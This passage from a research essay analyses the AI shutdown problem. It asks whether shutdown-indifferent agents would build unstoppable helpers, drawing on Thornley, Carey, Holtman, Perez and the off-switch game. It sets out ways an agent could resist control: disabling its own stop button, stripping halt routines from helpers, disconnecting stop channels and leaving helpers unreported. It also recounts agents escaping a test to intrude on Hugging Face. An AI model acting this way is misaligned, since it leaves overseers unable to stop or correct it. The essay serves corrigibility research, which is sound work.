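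On the parent's alignment problem, Thornley cites the law professor Salib (2024), who argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would find it roughly as hard to align a more capable successor as people find it to align an AI. Suppose training rewards a parent for making paperclips, and the parent makes them by bending metal. Since the two always went together, the parent may come to value bending metal instead of making paperclips. If it then trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but it would be a failure by the parent's standard because it would cast metal the parent could have bent.

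The parent can't easily fix this by copying its own goal into the successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters and, as Salib notes, nobody can yet identify a goal by inspecting them. He also describes an experiment with a simpler AI. Researchers trained it to open locked chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

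Salib's argument probably overstates the cost of removing a stop mechanism. He is writing about successors that are more capable than the parent. Training them means encouraging new strategies, which he expects to produce the new goals. A parent that is only removing a disposition to halt needs a helper with the same abilities and one response changed. *Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, might be enough. It usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training, though that can still be far more than a single helper's stop mechanism will ever use.

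D also depends on the parent's skill. Salib says that an AI that had solved alignment could improve itself without risk, though he expects solving alignment to take longer than learning to self-improve. D would also be low for a parent that could change one disposition without disturbing others. Researchers want this precision for correcting models, so progress on it could lower D for any parent that can use the same tools.

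An exact copy can have a different goal from its parent, because training usually rewards an agent only for what it does itself. Salib argues that if the parent has learned to maximise the metal that *it* bends, the copy will try to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete for metal. A stop disposition can also refer to the agent that has it. If the parent has learned to halt when somebody presses its own button, the copy will halt when somebody presses the copy's button, but the copy may not have one. Copying reproduces the disposition without extra work, but the parent still has to supply the button.

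### Stop mechanisms outside the model

Thornley's argument works best when the stop mechanism is in the model's parameters. But an agent built on a language model also needs software that passes the model instructions, runs the tools it calls and starts it again after each step. The stop mechanism may be in that software. For example, a few lines of code might check before each step whether anyone has ordered a halt, and end the program if so. A parent that copies only the parameters would then copy all of the model's abilities without the stop mechanism.

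How much removal costs therefore depends on how the parent makes the helper:

| What the parent does | Stop disposition in the parameters | Stop check in the surrounding software |
|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | Stays, and removing it takes retraining | Stays, and removing it takes a small edit |
| Copies the parameters and writes new software | Stays, but needs a channel for stop orders | Disappears unless the parent writes it again |
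| Fine-tunes a copy for a new task | May weaken by accident | Stays if the parent keeps the software |

If the parent copies everything, the removal cost D is positive even for the stop check, because deleting a few lines takes a moment. An indifferent parent has no reason to delete them, so it leaves them in. But a helper with a different job may need new software. The parent would then have to write the stop check again, so D is zero and only the building cost B remains. People may still think of the mechanism as inherited in this case.

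New software can also make a trained disposition useless. Suppose a model has learned to halt when the site manager tells it to, and the parent runs a copy in a program that doesn't accept messages from the site manager. The copy would still obey an order to halt, but the site manager can't stop it because no order can reach it. The parent doesn't have to retrain the model, so it avoids the alignment problem that was supposed to discourage it. This seems the most serious gap in the copying argument, because an indifferent parent wouldn't disconnect the channel for its own sake but also wouldn't put effort into connecting one.

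When a parent fine-tunes a copy for a new task, such as operating a crane, it is already doing most of the work of retraining, so removing the copy's disposition to halt might take only a few more examples. If the crane training happens to weaken that disposition, the parent has to do extra work to restore it, which counts in favour of the unstoppable helper.

A stop mechanism that halts an agent when it stops receiving messages can reduce the problem of helpers that lack a channel for stop commands. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman describes an operations centre that keeps sending the agent permission to continue, in messages signed with a secret key. A process in the agent's core treats the absence of these messages as a press of the stop button. If a copy keeps this process but loses contact with the centre, it halts. To keep the copy running, the parent would have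 to forge the messages or remove the process that checks for them. Removal still takes little extra work if the process is in software the parent is rewriting anyway, so it matters where designers put it.

### When removal brings a gain

Removing a stop mechanism can also free something useful. A backup battery can power another machine, and the computing power used by a stop check can go to other work. If removing a crane's emergency brake takes 0.3 units of effort, and the brake's motor is worth 0.5 units elsewhere, then D is −0.2.

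Ryan Carey built two games around this possibility in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In both, a person advises an AI system that is uncertain about what the person values. The system can take a safe option worth 1, or a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. The system can learn from the person's advice if its reward function is correct. But there is a 10% chance that the reward function contains a sign error, which makes the system value the −50 outcome at 54. With this error, the system takes the risky option whatever the person advises.

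The chance that the system is faulty and the risky option is the disastrous version is 10% × 50%, or 5%. The person loses 2.5 units on average from this possibility. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person can't expect a net gain without a shutdown button.

Carey then puts a shutdown button on the risky path and makes the system obey it. Now the person can always advise the safe option, and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky path anyway. A correct system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so this policy is worth 0.9 on average.

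The pair of games adds a detour around the button. Both games also use the paper's crude form of compensation, so the system loses nothing by shutting down once it reaches the button. They differ in what the detour does to the system's reward:

- In one game, the detour costs slightly more than the path past the button. The faulty system takes the path past the button, the person shuts it down, and the policy is still worth 0.9.
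- In the other game, the detour brings a slight gain, because the system can reuse the button's physical parts or computing resources. The faulty system takes the detour and the 5% chance of losing 50 returns. No advice the person could give has a positive expected value.

Carey describes the cost and the gain as trivial. The result for the person still depends on them, because compensation has cancelled every other difference between the two routes for the system. Letting people break the system's ties doesn't solve this, since a precisely indifferent system would be tied wherever it could shut down.

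Carey connects these games to helpers by describing the detour differently. Suppose the system could remove the parts of itself that carry out the safe option and the shutdown. What remained would take the risky option and could not shut down, just like a system that had taken the detour. It would in effect be a new agent that the old one had made. The system therefore preserves the new agent's ability to shut down when removing the parts costs something, and removes that ability when the parts are worth more elsewhere.

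This reasoning applies most directly to a successor that replaces the parent. Carey's games don't include a case like the crane, which works alongside the parent. But an indifferent parent would still weigh the work of removing the crane's brake against the value of the brake's parts.

Holtman's car factory shows how small the difference can be. In one simulation, the agent can press its own "stop making petrol cars" button or permanently disable it in step 3. Either action also multiplies that step's car output by a *production factor*. A step of making petrol cars is normally worth 20 units, so a 1% change in output is worth 0.2 units.

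| Production factor | Change in reward at step 3 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.4 | Leaves the button alone |
| 0.99 | −0.2 | Leaves the button alone |
| 1.00 | 0 | Is tied between leaving it alone, pressing it and disabling it |
| 1.01 | +0.2 | Presses it or disables it |
| 1.02 | +0.4 | Presses it or disables it |

If the agent disables the button, it makes petrol cars for the rest of the factory's life, although people would have stopped this after step 6. If it presses the button, it switches to electric cars three steps before people wanted the change. The compensation makes these two futures equally good for the agent, so at a factor of 1.01, an extra tenth of a car is enough to make it choose either one.

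Holtman thinks designers can usually keep the factor below 1 by making interference use up enough physical resources. His simulated agent can always tell 0.99 from 1.01, but a real parent might easily misjudge its output by a few percent. If it did, a 1% loss wouldn't reliably deter it from removing the button.

These results concern the parent's own button, but Holtman also tests how large an incentive an agent needs to alter its successor. Just before step 3, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the compensation from its reward function. The altered successor still responds to the button, but it lobbies to delay the press. The original agent rejects four cars but accepts six.

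In this test, the alteration takes little work, but the successor then makes one fewer car in every step it spends lobbying, and the original agent counts those cars as a loss. Salib's parent has a similar reason not to retrain its successor, because the retrained successor may do the parent's job worse. But this reason doesn't protect a stop mechanism that is separate from the job, such as a crane's halt routine.

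Armstrong had foreseen something like the cat. He expected that an indifferent AI would keep its indifference when it rewrote its own utility function, unless indifference became a disadvantage, for example because another agent had sworn to blow up every indifferent AI. He warned that even without such a threat the AI might undermine its indifference in other ways, and that self-improving systems would need great care. The cat offers a reward instead of a threat, and a reward of six petrol cars is enough to make indifference a disadvantage.

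### The number of copies

A parent may have to remove a stop mechanism only once. After it has retrained one copy, copying the altered parameters takes no more resources than copying the original ones. The cost of removal is then spread over every helper it makes, while each helper without the mechanism adds its own saving.

Suppose removal costs 500 units once and saves 0.2 units per copy. The saving could be upkeep, or work that a copy would lose when somebody interrupts it. These figures are invented, but they show how the choice changes with scale:

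| Number of copies | Total saving | Cost of removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 500 | The mechanism stays |
| 2,500 | 500 | 500 | Tie |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | The mechanism goes |

For n copies, the cost balance per copy is:

Δ = 500/n − 0.2

Δ is +0.3 at 1,000 copies and −0.15 at 10,000. As the number of copies, n, grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. An inherited stop mechanism is therefore most secure when the parent makes a few helpers and least secure when it makes many, which is also when people would most need it.

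The risk that retraining goes wrong does not shrink in the same way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that retraining gives every altered copy a goal the parent dislikes, and that the parent then loses 30 units per copy. The expected loss is 0.3 units per copy, which is more than the 0.2 saved by removing the mechanism, so the parent keeps it however many copies it makes. This is the strongest version of the copying argument, because the total expected loss grows with the number of helpers.

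But the parent can reduce that risk with more testing. If it spends another 1,000 units and cuts the chance of failure to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 0.03 per copy and the net saving is 0.17. The one-off cost is now 1,500 units, which the parent recovers after about 8,800 copies. At 10,000 copies, it is 200 units better off removing the mechanism.

Replacing the model often can instead lead the parent to keep the stop mechanism. With the simpler figures, the parent's 10,000 copies might be divided equally among five versions of a model, each with the stop mechanism trained in. If the parent has to repeat the removal for each version, removal would take 500 units to save 400, so the mechanism stays in all five. Variety has a similar effect, because a parent with 100 different kinds of helper, each needing its own removal work, can't spread one removal across all of them.

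Removal is also more likely to be worthwhile when parents can share the result. Ten parents that make 1,000 copies each would all leave the mechanism in if they acted separately. If they had the same goal and could exchange parameters, one of them could spend the 500 units and all ten could use the result, for a total saving of 2,000 units. If somebody else has already published a version without the stop mechanism, a parent that can download it for free spends nothing on removal, so the saving of 0.2 units is enough to decide the choice even for a single copy.

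## What the parent loses and gains when a helper can be interrupted

The parent spends resources building or removing a stop mechanism even if nobody ever uses it. The other two terms in the cost balance, lost output (L) and the parent's control (C), depend on what happens when somebody uses it.

L seems to count heavily against stoppable helpers, because a helper that nobody can stop gets more work done. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which describes an AI made of two subagents that must agree on every action, makes a version of this argument. An agent that followed its normal goal until someone pressed the shutdown button might create child agents that resist shutdown, since this would probably bring it more utility.

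This is true of an agent that plans for its button being pressed. But an indifferent parent plans as if nobody will press its button (Theorem 5), so whether it benefits from an unstoppable helper depends on what would interrupt the helper. The three cases below apply the theorem to helpers. Their reasoning and figures don't come from any of the papers.

### One button for the parent and its helpers

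Suppose a crane will produce 100 units over a project if uninterrupted, and there is a 30% chance that somebody presses the site's only shutdown button halfway through. Pressing it stops the parent and any stoppable crane, while an unstoppable crane carries on to the end. An ordinary maximiser of normal utility values the stoppable crane at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 units and the unstoppable one at 100, so it would give up as many as 15 units to have the unstoppable crane.

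The indifferent parent values both cranes at 100. If nobody presses the button, both cranes produce the same amount. If somebody does, the compensation gives the parent what it would have expected without the press, and the unstoppable crane's extra 50 units add nothing to that. L is therefore zero, and it stays zero even if the chance of a press rises to 90%.

The parent may still build the unstoppable crane, but only to save the cost of the halt routine. If the routine costs 0.1 units, a saving of 0.2 units elsewhere would change its choice, whereas the ordinary maximiser would need a saving of more than 15 units.

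### A separate switch for the helper

Now suppose the crane has its own switch, which the site manager can use while the parent keeps working. Theorem 5 covers only the parent's button, so the parent treats a halted crane as ordinary lost output, like a day of bad weather. If there is a 2% chance that the manager stops the crane and the parent loses output worth 100, L is 2. With a switch that costs 0.1, the cost balance is:

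Δ = −0.1 − 2 = −2.1

Here the parent has a real preference for the unstoppable crane, and L is twenty times the cost of the switch. The parent now has a reason to remove an inherited halt routine, since removal takes 0.5 units and saves it 2. If the crane already has a switch, the parent also has a reason to hide it or to talk the manager out of using it. The designers made the parent indifferent to its own shutdown button, but it treats the crane's switch as an ordinary goal-seeker would.

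The size of L depends on how long a halt lasts. If the manager restarts the crane within an hour and the parent loses only half a unit, the same 2% chance gives an expected loss of 0.01 units. Existing rules leave the length of a halt open. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveys forty instruments of AI governance and finds that only seven have binding requirements about stopping, and none of those fully sets out when a stopped system may restart. Perez also describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and didn't finish restoring access until 1 July. A parent that expected stops this broad and this long would have a much stronger reason to avoid stoppable helpers.

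A halt can also benefit the parent. If the manager stops the crane because she has noticed a frayed cable, the parent loses some lifting but keeps the crane. Suppose the parent loses 100 units at each halt, but half of the halts prevent an accident in which it would have lost 300. It then gains 50 units from the average halt, so with a 2% chance of a halt, L is −1. The parent's preference for an unstoppable helper therefore depends on whether it thinks people stop helpers for reasons that matter to its own goal.

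### Faults and false alarms

A stop mechanism may also halt a helper when it shouldn't. Perez points out that people can fail to press an escalator's red stop button when it's needed, or press it without cause. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. But anyone may press the button, and a needless sudden stop may injure people. Perez describes a similar false alarm in software, where an agent shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

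False alarms count against the stoppable helper unless they also register as a press of the parent's own button. Suppose a crane halts whenever it loses its radio link. If this has a 1% chance of happening each month and each halt loses 5 units, L is 0.6 over a year, six times the 0.1 units needed for a switch. But if the fault also registers as a press of the parent's button, the compensation covers the loss and L is zero. This could happen under Holtman's scheme of signed permission messages if the fault also cuts the parent's link, because the agent treats silence from the operations centre as a press.

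The parent loses output when a stop mechanism halts the crane by mistake, but it loses nothing when the mechanism fails to respond to a human order, unless the halt would have helped the parent too. So if people required the parent to install a mechanism, it would prefer one that does nothing when it breaks. A safety engineer would usually want one that stops the crane when it breaks, such as a brake that closes when its power fails. Both would want the mechanism to check who gave the order, since the parent also loses output when its helpers obey strangers.

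### The value of being able to change plans

L can turn an indifferent parent's slight preference for unstoppable helpers into a strong one. But in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman argues that an agent in an unpredictable world can expect more utility from helpers that it can stop and redirect, even if the control features use more resources. This is because the agent doesn't know exactly which sub-goals, or intermediate steps towards its main goal, it will be pursuing later. Economists call the worth of being able to decide later *option value*.

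Suppose a helper makes steel frames for ten weeks, and each week's frames are worth 10 units to the parent. There is a 20% chance that the client will switch to concrete after four weeks. Frames made after the switch are useless and waste 2 units of steel a week. If the parent can redirect the helper, the helper can spend the last six weeks making concrete moulds worth 8 units a week instead.

| What the parent can do | Value if the plan stays the same | Value if the plan changes | Expected value |
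|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stop nor redirect the helper | 100 | 40 − 12 = 28 | 85.6 |
| Stop the helper | 100 | 40 | 88.0 |
| Stop and redirect the helper | 100 | 40 + 48 = 88 | 97.6 |

If building the control features takes 3 units, a helper that the parent can stop and redirect is worth 94.6 units, 9 more than one it can't control. The features are worth building whenever the chance of a change is above 5%. Most of the gain comes from being able to redirect the helper. Being able to stop it adds only 2.4 units, so a stop command that took 3 units to build wouldn't be worth building on its own.

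Holtman uses this argument to show that his agents meet the requirement about helpers. He assumes that option value will cover cases like the engine line, which his reward functions ignore, and says he would welcome extra safety layers. The assumption seems plausible for a long project with many possible changes of plan. It is less plausible for a helper that runs for an hour on one fixed task, or for a parent that forecasts very well.

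Holtman's simulations don't test the argument, because the simulated agents predict the future perfectly and so gain nothing from keeping their options open. The indifferent parent also ignores any change of plan that reaches it as a press of its own button, so the parent in the car factory saw no advantage in a petrol line that it could stop. It would have seen one if it had expected petrol cars to stop selling without a button press.

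### Who holds the switch

Option value gives the parent a reason to build helpers that are stoppable by the parent, which isn't the same as building helpers that people can stop. Suppose that letting people stop the frame-making helper adds 0.1 units for another switch and 2 units in expected interruptions. The parent then has three choices:

| Who can stop the helper | Value to the parent |
|---|---|
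| Nobody | 85.6 |
| Only the parent | 94.6 |
| The parent and people | 92.5 |

If the parent had to choose between a helper that everyone can stop and one that nobody can, it would build the first, by a margin of 6.9 units. It does better still with a private command, so C helps people only if the parent can't easily separate its own control from theirs, for example because every controller it can buy accepts orders from both.

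If only the parent has a shutdown button, people can stop the helper by pressing that button and letting the parent pass the order on, as they do with the second assembly line in Holtman's simulation. The order gets through only if the parent still exists, can contact the helper and works properly.

If a fire destroys the parent's computer, the parent can't send the stop signal, and the helper keeps following its last instructions. People could cause the same problem by cutting the parent's power in an emergency, because no other machine can stop the helpers.

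The parent may also survive but lose contact with the helper. It can then obey the button press and send the shutdown signal, but the signal won't arrive. Designers could deal with both problems by making the helper halt whenever it stops hearing from the parent. But then every dropped connection would halt the helper, and the parent counts those false alarms as a loss, so it has a reason not to build the helper this way.

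The problem is worse when the parent is faulty, because people are then especially likely to want its helpers stopped. Holtman imagines a weasel that gets into an agent's core, chews the wiring and scrambles the agent's reward function. He concludes that no agent could be correctable in a world with such a weasel, and he leaves open how safe his agents would remain after a successful attack. A damaged parent might ignore its button, or shut itself down without telling its helpers to stop. If the crane has its own switch, the site manager can stop it whatever state the parent is in. Soares and colleagues similarly worried that a capable system that has created subsystems may be very difficult to correct without its cooperation.

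Perez reaches a similar conclusion from law, arguing that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. Since a language model acts only through the software around it, whoever controls that software's passwords and network connections can halt the activity, whatever the model writes. This lets people stop some helpers that were built without a stop mechanism.

An incident in July 2026 shows how useful such outside controls can be. About 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents. These agents were running side by side in a test rather than as a parent's helpers, but Hugging Face was in much the same position as people facing a helper that takes orders only from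 its parent. It couldn't order the agents to stop, so it had to use its own defences. Such defences protect only the systems that have them, and Perez warns that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

### The off-switch game

An agent with a different kind of goal could value people's power to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot has a plan, which it can carry out immediately without giving the person a say. It can also announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Its third option is to switch itself off, which is worth 0.

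Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. The person knows which is true. If the robot acts immediately, the plan's expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If it waits, the person will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10, or 7. The robot therefore expects to gain 6 units by leaving the switch in working order.

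Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting if the person is rational. It strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad, because the person's decision carries information about the plan. If lightning switched the robot off 30% of the time regardless of the plan's value, waiting to carry out a plan with an expected value of 1 would be worth only 0.7, and the robot would do better to act immediately.

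The indifferent parent treats the site manager's order much as this robot treats lightning. Its normal utility is fixed, so it can't learn from an order that the building isn't worth finishing. It can learn only facts from the manager, such as the state of a cable.

The game covers only the robot's own switch, but the same reasoning applies to helpers. Suppose the robot is a parent and the uncertain plan is a helper's job. The parent gains 6 units if the person can stop the helper, so L is −6. Subtracting 0.1 for the switch gives a Δ of +5.9. This favours stoppable helpers much more strongly than option value does, because the parent benefits from the person's judgement as well as from its own control.

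The parent could get some of that benefit in other ways, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot in their model can learn what the person wants only from the use of the switch. With other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. Likewise, a parent might ask people what they want and then build a helper that only the parent can stop.

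### People who make mistakes

The gain also depends on how reliable people are. Suppose the person in the example gives the wrong order with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e, or 7 − 13e. Acting immediately is worth 1, so the robot waits unless the person is wrong more than about 46% of the time.

A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it is 95% sure that the plan is good, it expects 8.5 from acting and 9.5 − 10.5e from waiting, so it waits only if the person is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

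gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × P

Here s is how quickly, on average, the person becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises, and P is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's decisions were random, and the first is what it gains because they aren't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement.

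Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. It would be more willing to wait but less able to pick a useful plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss is larger when the robot has more plans to choose from.

People may also lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI assistant who want the same outcome but may each see only part of the situation. If a site manager halts the crane whenever dust hides it from her, the parent can infer something about the dust from her order but little about the load. The more often she halts the crane for this reason, the less the parent can learn from her orders and the more it loses from each one.

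### When the parent misunderstands what people want

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey objects that the robot's incentive to accept shutdown disappears if its model of people's wishes is wrong. A sign error like the one in his games would be enough. Suppose such an error makes the parent value the −20 outcome in the figures above at +20. It now expects 13 from an unstoppable helper and only 7 from a stoppable one, because it knows the person will stop the plan it considers best. It therefore expects to lose 6 units from the person's switch, the same amount the correct parent gained.

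The proofs in the off-switch game assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about what the person wants. Carey thinks this is too much to assume for a shutdown button, because people need the button most when other safeguards have failed. To be safe in this way, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and its designers would have to get every necessary shortcut and approximation right.

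Testing the model against people's behaviour may not reveal the error. One proposed test makes a system follow instructions for a while, then lets it act on its own only if its model has predicted those instructions accurately. Carey imagines a system that treats two actions as one and always performs the worse of them. Because it can't tell them apart, it predicts the person's instructions perfectly, so it passes the test and keeps choosing the worse action. If the better action was to shut down, the system would never shut down.

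Soares and colleagues had already raised a similar problem. They imagine an agent that tries to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and is uncertain about what produces it, but not about whether it is the right goal. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off.

The off-switch game therefore gives the best reason for a parent to let people stop its helpers, but this reason is least reliable when the parent has misunderstood what people want. Carey recommends a verified shutdown module and wants a system to have "some small incentive" to keep it, even if there are serious errors elsewhere in the system's design. A small incentive would be enough for an indifferent parent. But to protect people from the parent's helpers, the incentive would have to cover the helpers' modules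 as well as the parent's own, and it couldn't depend on the parent being right about what people want.

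## Agents that lack a preference instead of being indifferent

A small cost can decide which helper a utility-indifferent parent builds. Thornley's agents instead have preferential gaps about when shutdown comes, meaning that they lack a preference between histories of different lengths and a small improvement to either one doesn't create a preference. These gaps mostly don't protect the choice of helper from small costs, because a stop mechanism has a cost in histories of every length and the gaps don't cover comparisons between histories of the same length.

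### From POST to Neutrality+

Thornley calls a possible life of the agent a *trajectory*. Its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. His condition, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

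Suppose a POST agent wants paperclips. If shutdown comes on Tuesday either way, it prefers five paperclips to four. But it has no preference between four paperclips with shutdown on Tuesday and a million with shutdown on Wednesday, so it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

In the real world, an agent usually picks a *lottery*, which gives each trajectory some probability, rather than a single trajectory. Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives any shutdown time a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could raise it. Blocking the button and leaving it alone therefore make the same shutdown times possible, but with different probabilities.

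To work out what a POST agent does with lotteries, Thornley adds an assumption about competence. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours. You wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference about when shutdown comes won't give anything up to make one time more likely than another. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*, and he earlier called a similar condition *Timestep Dominance*. The exact condition for Neutrality is that the agent chooses X over Y if X is at least as good given every possible shutdown time and better given at least one.

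Neutrality doesn't settle a choice between earning $1 today and $3 tomorrow. The first is better if shutdown comes tonight, and the second is better if it comes later. *Neutrality+* does settle it. The agent maximises expected utility while ignoring its effect on when shutdown comes:

value of X = Σ w(t) × v(X, t)

Here v(X, t) is the utility the agent expects from X if shutdown comes at time t, and w(t) is a weight that the agent's actions can't change. Thornley builds these weights into the scale of the utility function. Designers could set them in training so that, for example, the agent acts as if early shutdown were half as likely as late shutdown.

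Thornley points out that the preference gaps have served their purpose by this point. A Neutrality+ agent has complete preferences over the lotteries it will meet in use. If two helpers have equal value on the formula above, the agent is indifferent between them in the ordinary sense, so an extra penny on either side would decide its choice.

### Whose running time counts

Thornley defines a trajectory's length by when the agent itself, here the parent, shuts down, and he suggests that "shutdown" can mean the arrival of a particular signal. If a crane keeps running for a month after the parent has shut down, that month doesn't add to the trajectory's length, so POST doesn't restrict the parent's preferences about what the crane does in that time.

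The effect on helpers depends on whether the parent cares about events after its own shutdown. Thornley doesn't work through these cases, and the figures are invented:

- Suppose the parent wants as much lifting as possible, whenever it happens. An unstoppable crane that lifts another 50 units after the parent's shutdown is worth 50 more given every shutdown time. The parent would give up almost 50 units to build it. A utility-indifferent parent wouldn't, because its compensation already covers that loss.
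- Suppose the parent counts damage after its shutdown. In the earlier example of 99 against 100, it would then count the 1,000 units of damage that the compensation had cancelled, and it would build the stoppable crane.
- Suppose training has made the parent indifferent to everything after its shutdown, as Thornley assumes in his earlier discussion of helpers. Neither the extra lifting nor the damage counts, and small costs decide again.

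The second case is an advantage over utility indifference, but it requires the parent to have learned the right preferences, and Thornley offers POST as a safeguard for when training has produced the wrong ones.

Designers might try to fix this by counting the helpers' running time too, so that a trajectory ends only when the parent and all its helpers have stopped. An unstoppable crane would then make longer trajectories more likely, but a neutral parent wouldn't give anything up to cause or prevent that. If including a halt routine left the parent 0.1 units worse off at every trajectory length, it would still leave the routine out.

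### A difference of 0.1

Suppose the parent's own history is, by default, equally likely to be short or long. The parent can build a stoppable helper, or an unstoppable one that also guards the parent's shutdown button. Guarding the button costs 0.1 units and makes the long history 99% likely. The Neutrality+ agent in this example gives the two lengths equal weight.

| | Value if short | Value if long | Chance of long | Ordinary maximiser | Neutrality+ agent |
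|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppable helper | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| Unstoppable helper | 9.9 | 19.9 | 99% | 19.8 | 14.9 |

The ordinary maximiser builds the unstoppable helper and gains 4.8 units. The Neutrality+ agent builds the stoppable one, because it would lose 0.1 units by adding the guard and gives no weight to the longer life the guard provides.

Now suppose the guard is free and the stop mechanism costs 0.1 units:

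| | Value if short | Value if long | Chance of long | Ordinary maximiser | Neutrality+ agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppable helper | 9.9 | 19.9 | 50% | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Unstoppable helper | 10 | 20 | 99% | 19.9 | 15 |

The Neutrality+ agent now builds the unstoppable helper, whatever the weights, because this helper is better by 0.1 units in both histories. POST has removed the large incentive to guard the button, which is a considerable achievement, but the same small costs still determine which helper the agent builds, as they do under utility indifference.

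The cost balance needs only one change for these agents. The parent works out a separate balance for each shutdown time and takes the weighted sum:

Δ = Σ w(t) × Δ(t)

The weights matter when the balance is negative at some times and positive at others. Suppose a halt routine costs 0.1 units, but in a long history it also saves 0.4 by letting the parent stop a crane when a load slips. The balance is then −0.1 in a short history and +0.3 in the long one. With equal weights, Δ is +0.1 and the parent includes the routine. The parent leaves it out if the short history has more than 75% of the weight. At 90%, for example, Δ is −0.06.

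### When the stop mechanism is the extra work

Thornley's proof that neutral agents allow shutdown applies only when resisting hinders the agent's goal. He expects it almost always does, because resistance uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could put toward that goal. That seems right for the parent agent's own shutdown button. But when the agent writes a helper from scratch, including a halt routine uses those resources, so the agent saves them by building a helper that can't be stopped.

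One of Thornley's exceptions is close to this case. An agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley calls this accidental resistance and recommends giving the agent several shutdown mechanisms, since it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This remedy is sensible for the factory, but it would work less well for helpers. A parent agent saves effort every time it leaves out a halt routine, so the omission isn't due to chance, and the parent would leave out a second and third routine for the same reason.

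In an online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, which reports training experiments, Thornley concedes that POST by itself "doesn't give us any guarantees" about helpers. A POST agent will create helpers if doing so looks good enough given each possible shutdown time. He relies partly on the copying argument instead, but it doesn't cover helpers that run on new software.

### The robot that resists on the parent's behalf

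In another of Thornley's examples, a neutral agent strictly prefers to build a helper that resists shutdown. The agent earns $1 in each of the first two time steps and watches a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the agent will earn nothing in the third step and then shut down. If it lands the other way, people will probably shut the agent down before the third step, but it will earn $3 in that step if they don't. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only in the second case.

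| | No robot | Free robot | Robot costing $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of late shutdown, nothing in step 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of late shutdown, $3 in step 3 | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Expected total given early shutdown | $2 | $2 | $1 |
| Expected total given late shutdown | $2.50 | $3.33 | $2.33 |

If the robot costs nothing, the agent builds it. The total given early shutdown is the same with or without the robot, but late shutdown coincides with the $3 more often when the robot is built. Soares and colleagues illustrated this "managing the news" problem with a mechanical arm.

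The Neutrality+ agent doesn't build the robot at a price of $1. But with equal weights, the robot raises the average of the two totals by about 42 cents, so the agent builds it at any price below that. Making the unstoppable helper slightly more expensive therefore won't always keep an agent from building it, even if the agent satisfies Neutrality+ perfectly.

Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice. The agent has to commit the robot before the toss, because resisting wouldn't be worthwhile afterwards. Such commitments take resources, and people can try to increase the amount required.

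### Would people notice?

Thornley also argues that people would probably notice a neutral agent making unstoppable helpers, because hiding them would only help the agent avoid an early shutdown, and it won't use extra resources for that. In his example, the agent can build a robot secretly, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly, with a 99% chance. The neutral agent builds it openly because that takes slightly fewer resources.

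This works if hiding a helper takes more effort than disclosing it. Suppose a parent starts its helpers on a company's servers. If the servers automatically record every new program, the parent would have to tamper with the record to hide a helper, and it has no reason to. But if a helper is recorded only when the parent files a report, the parent won't make the effort, and people won't find out about the helper even though the parent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

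Even people who know that a helper exists may not know whether it has a halt routine. A crane without one looks like any other crane, so they would have to try to stop it or read its software to find out.

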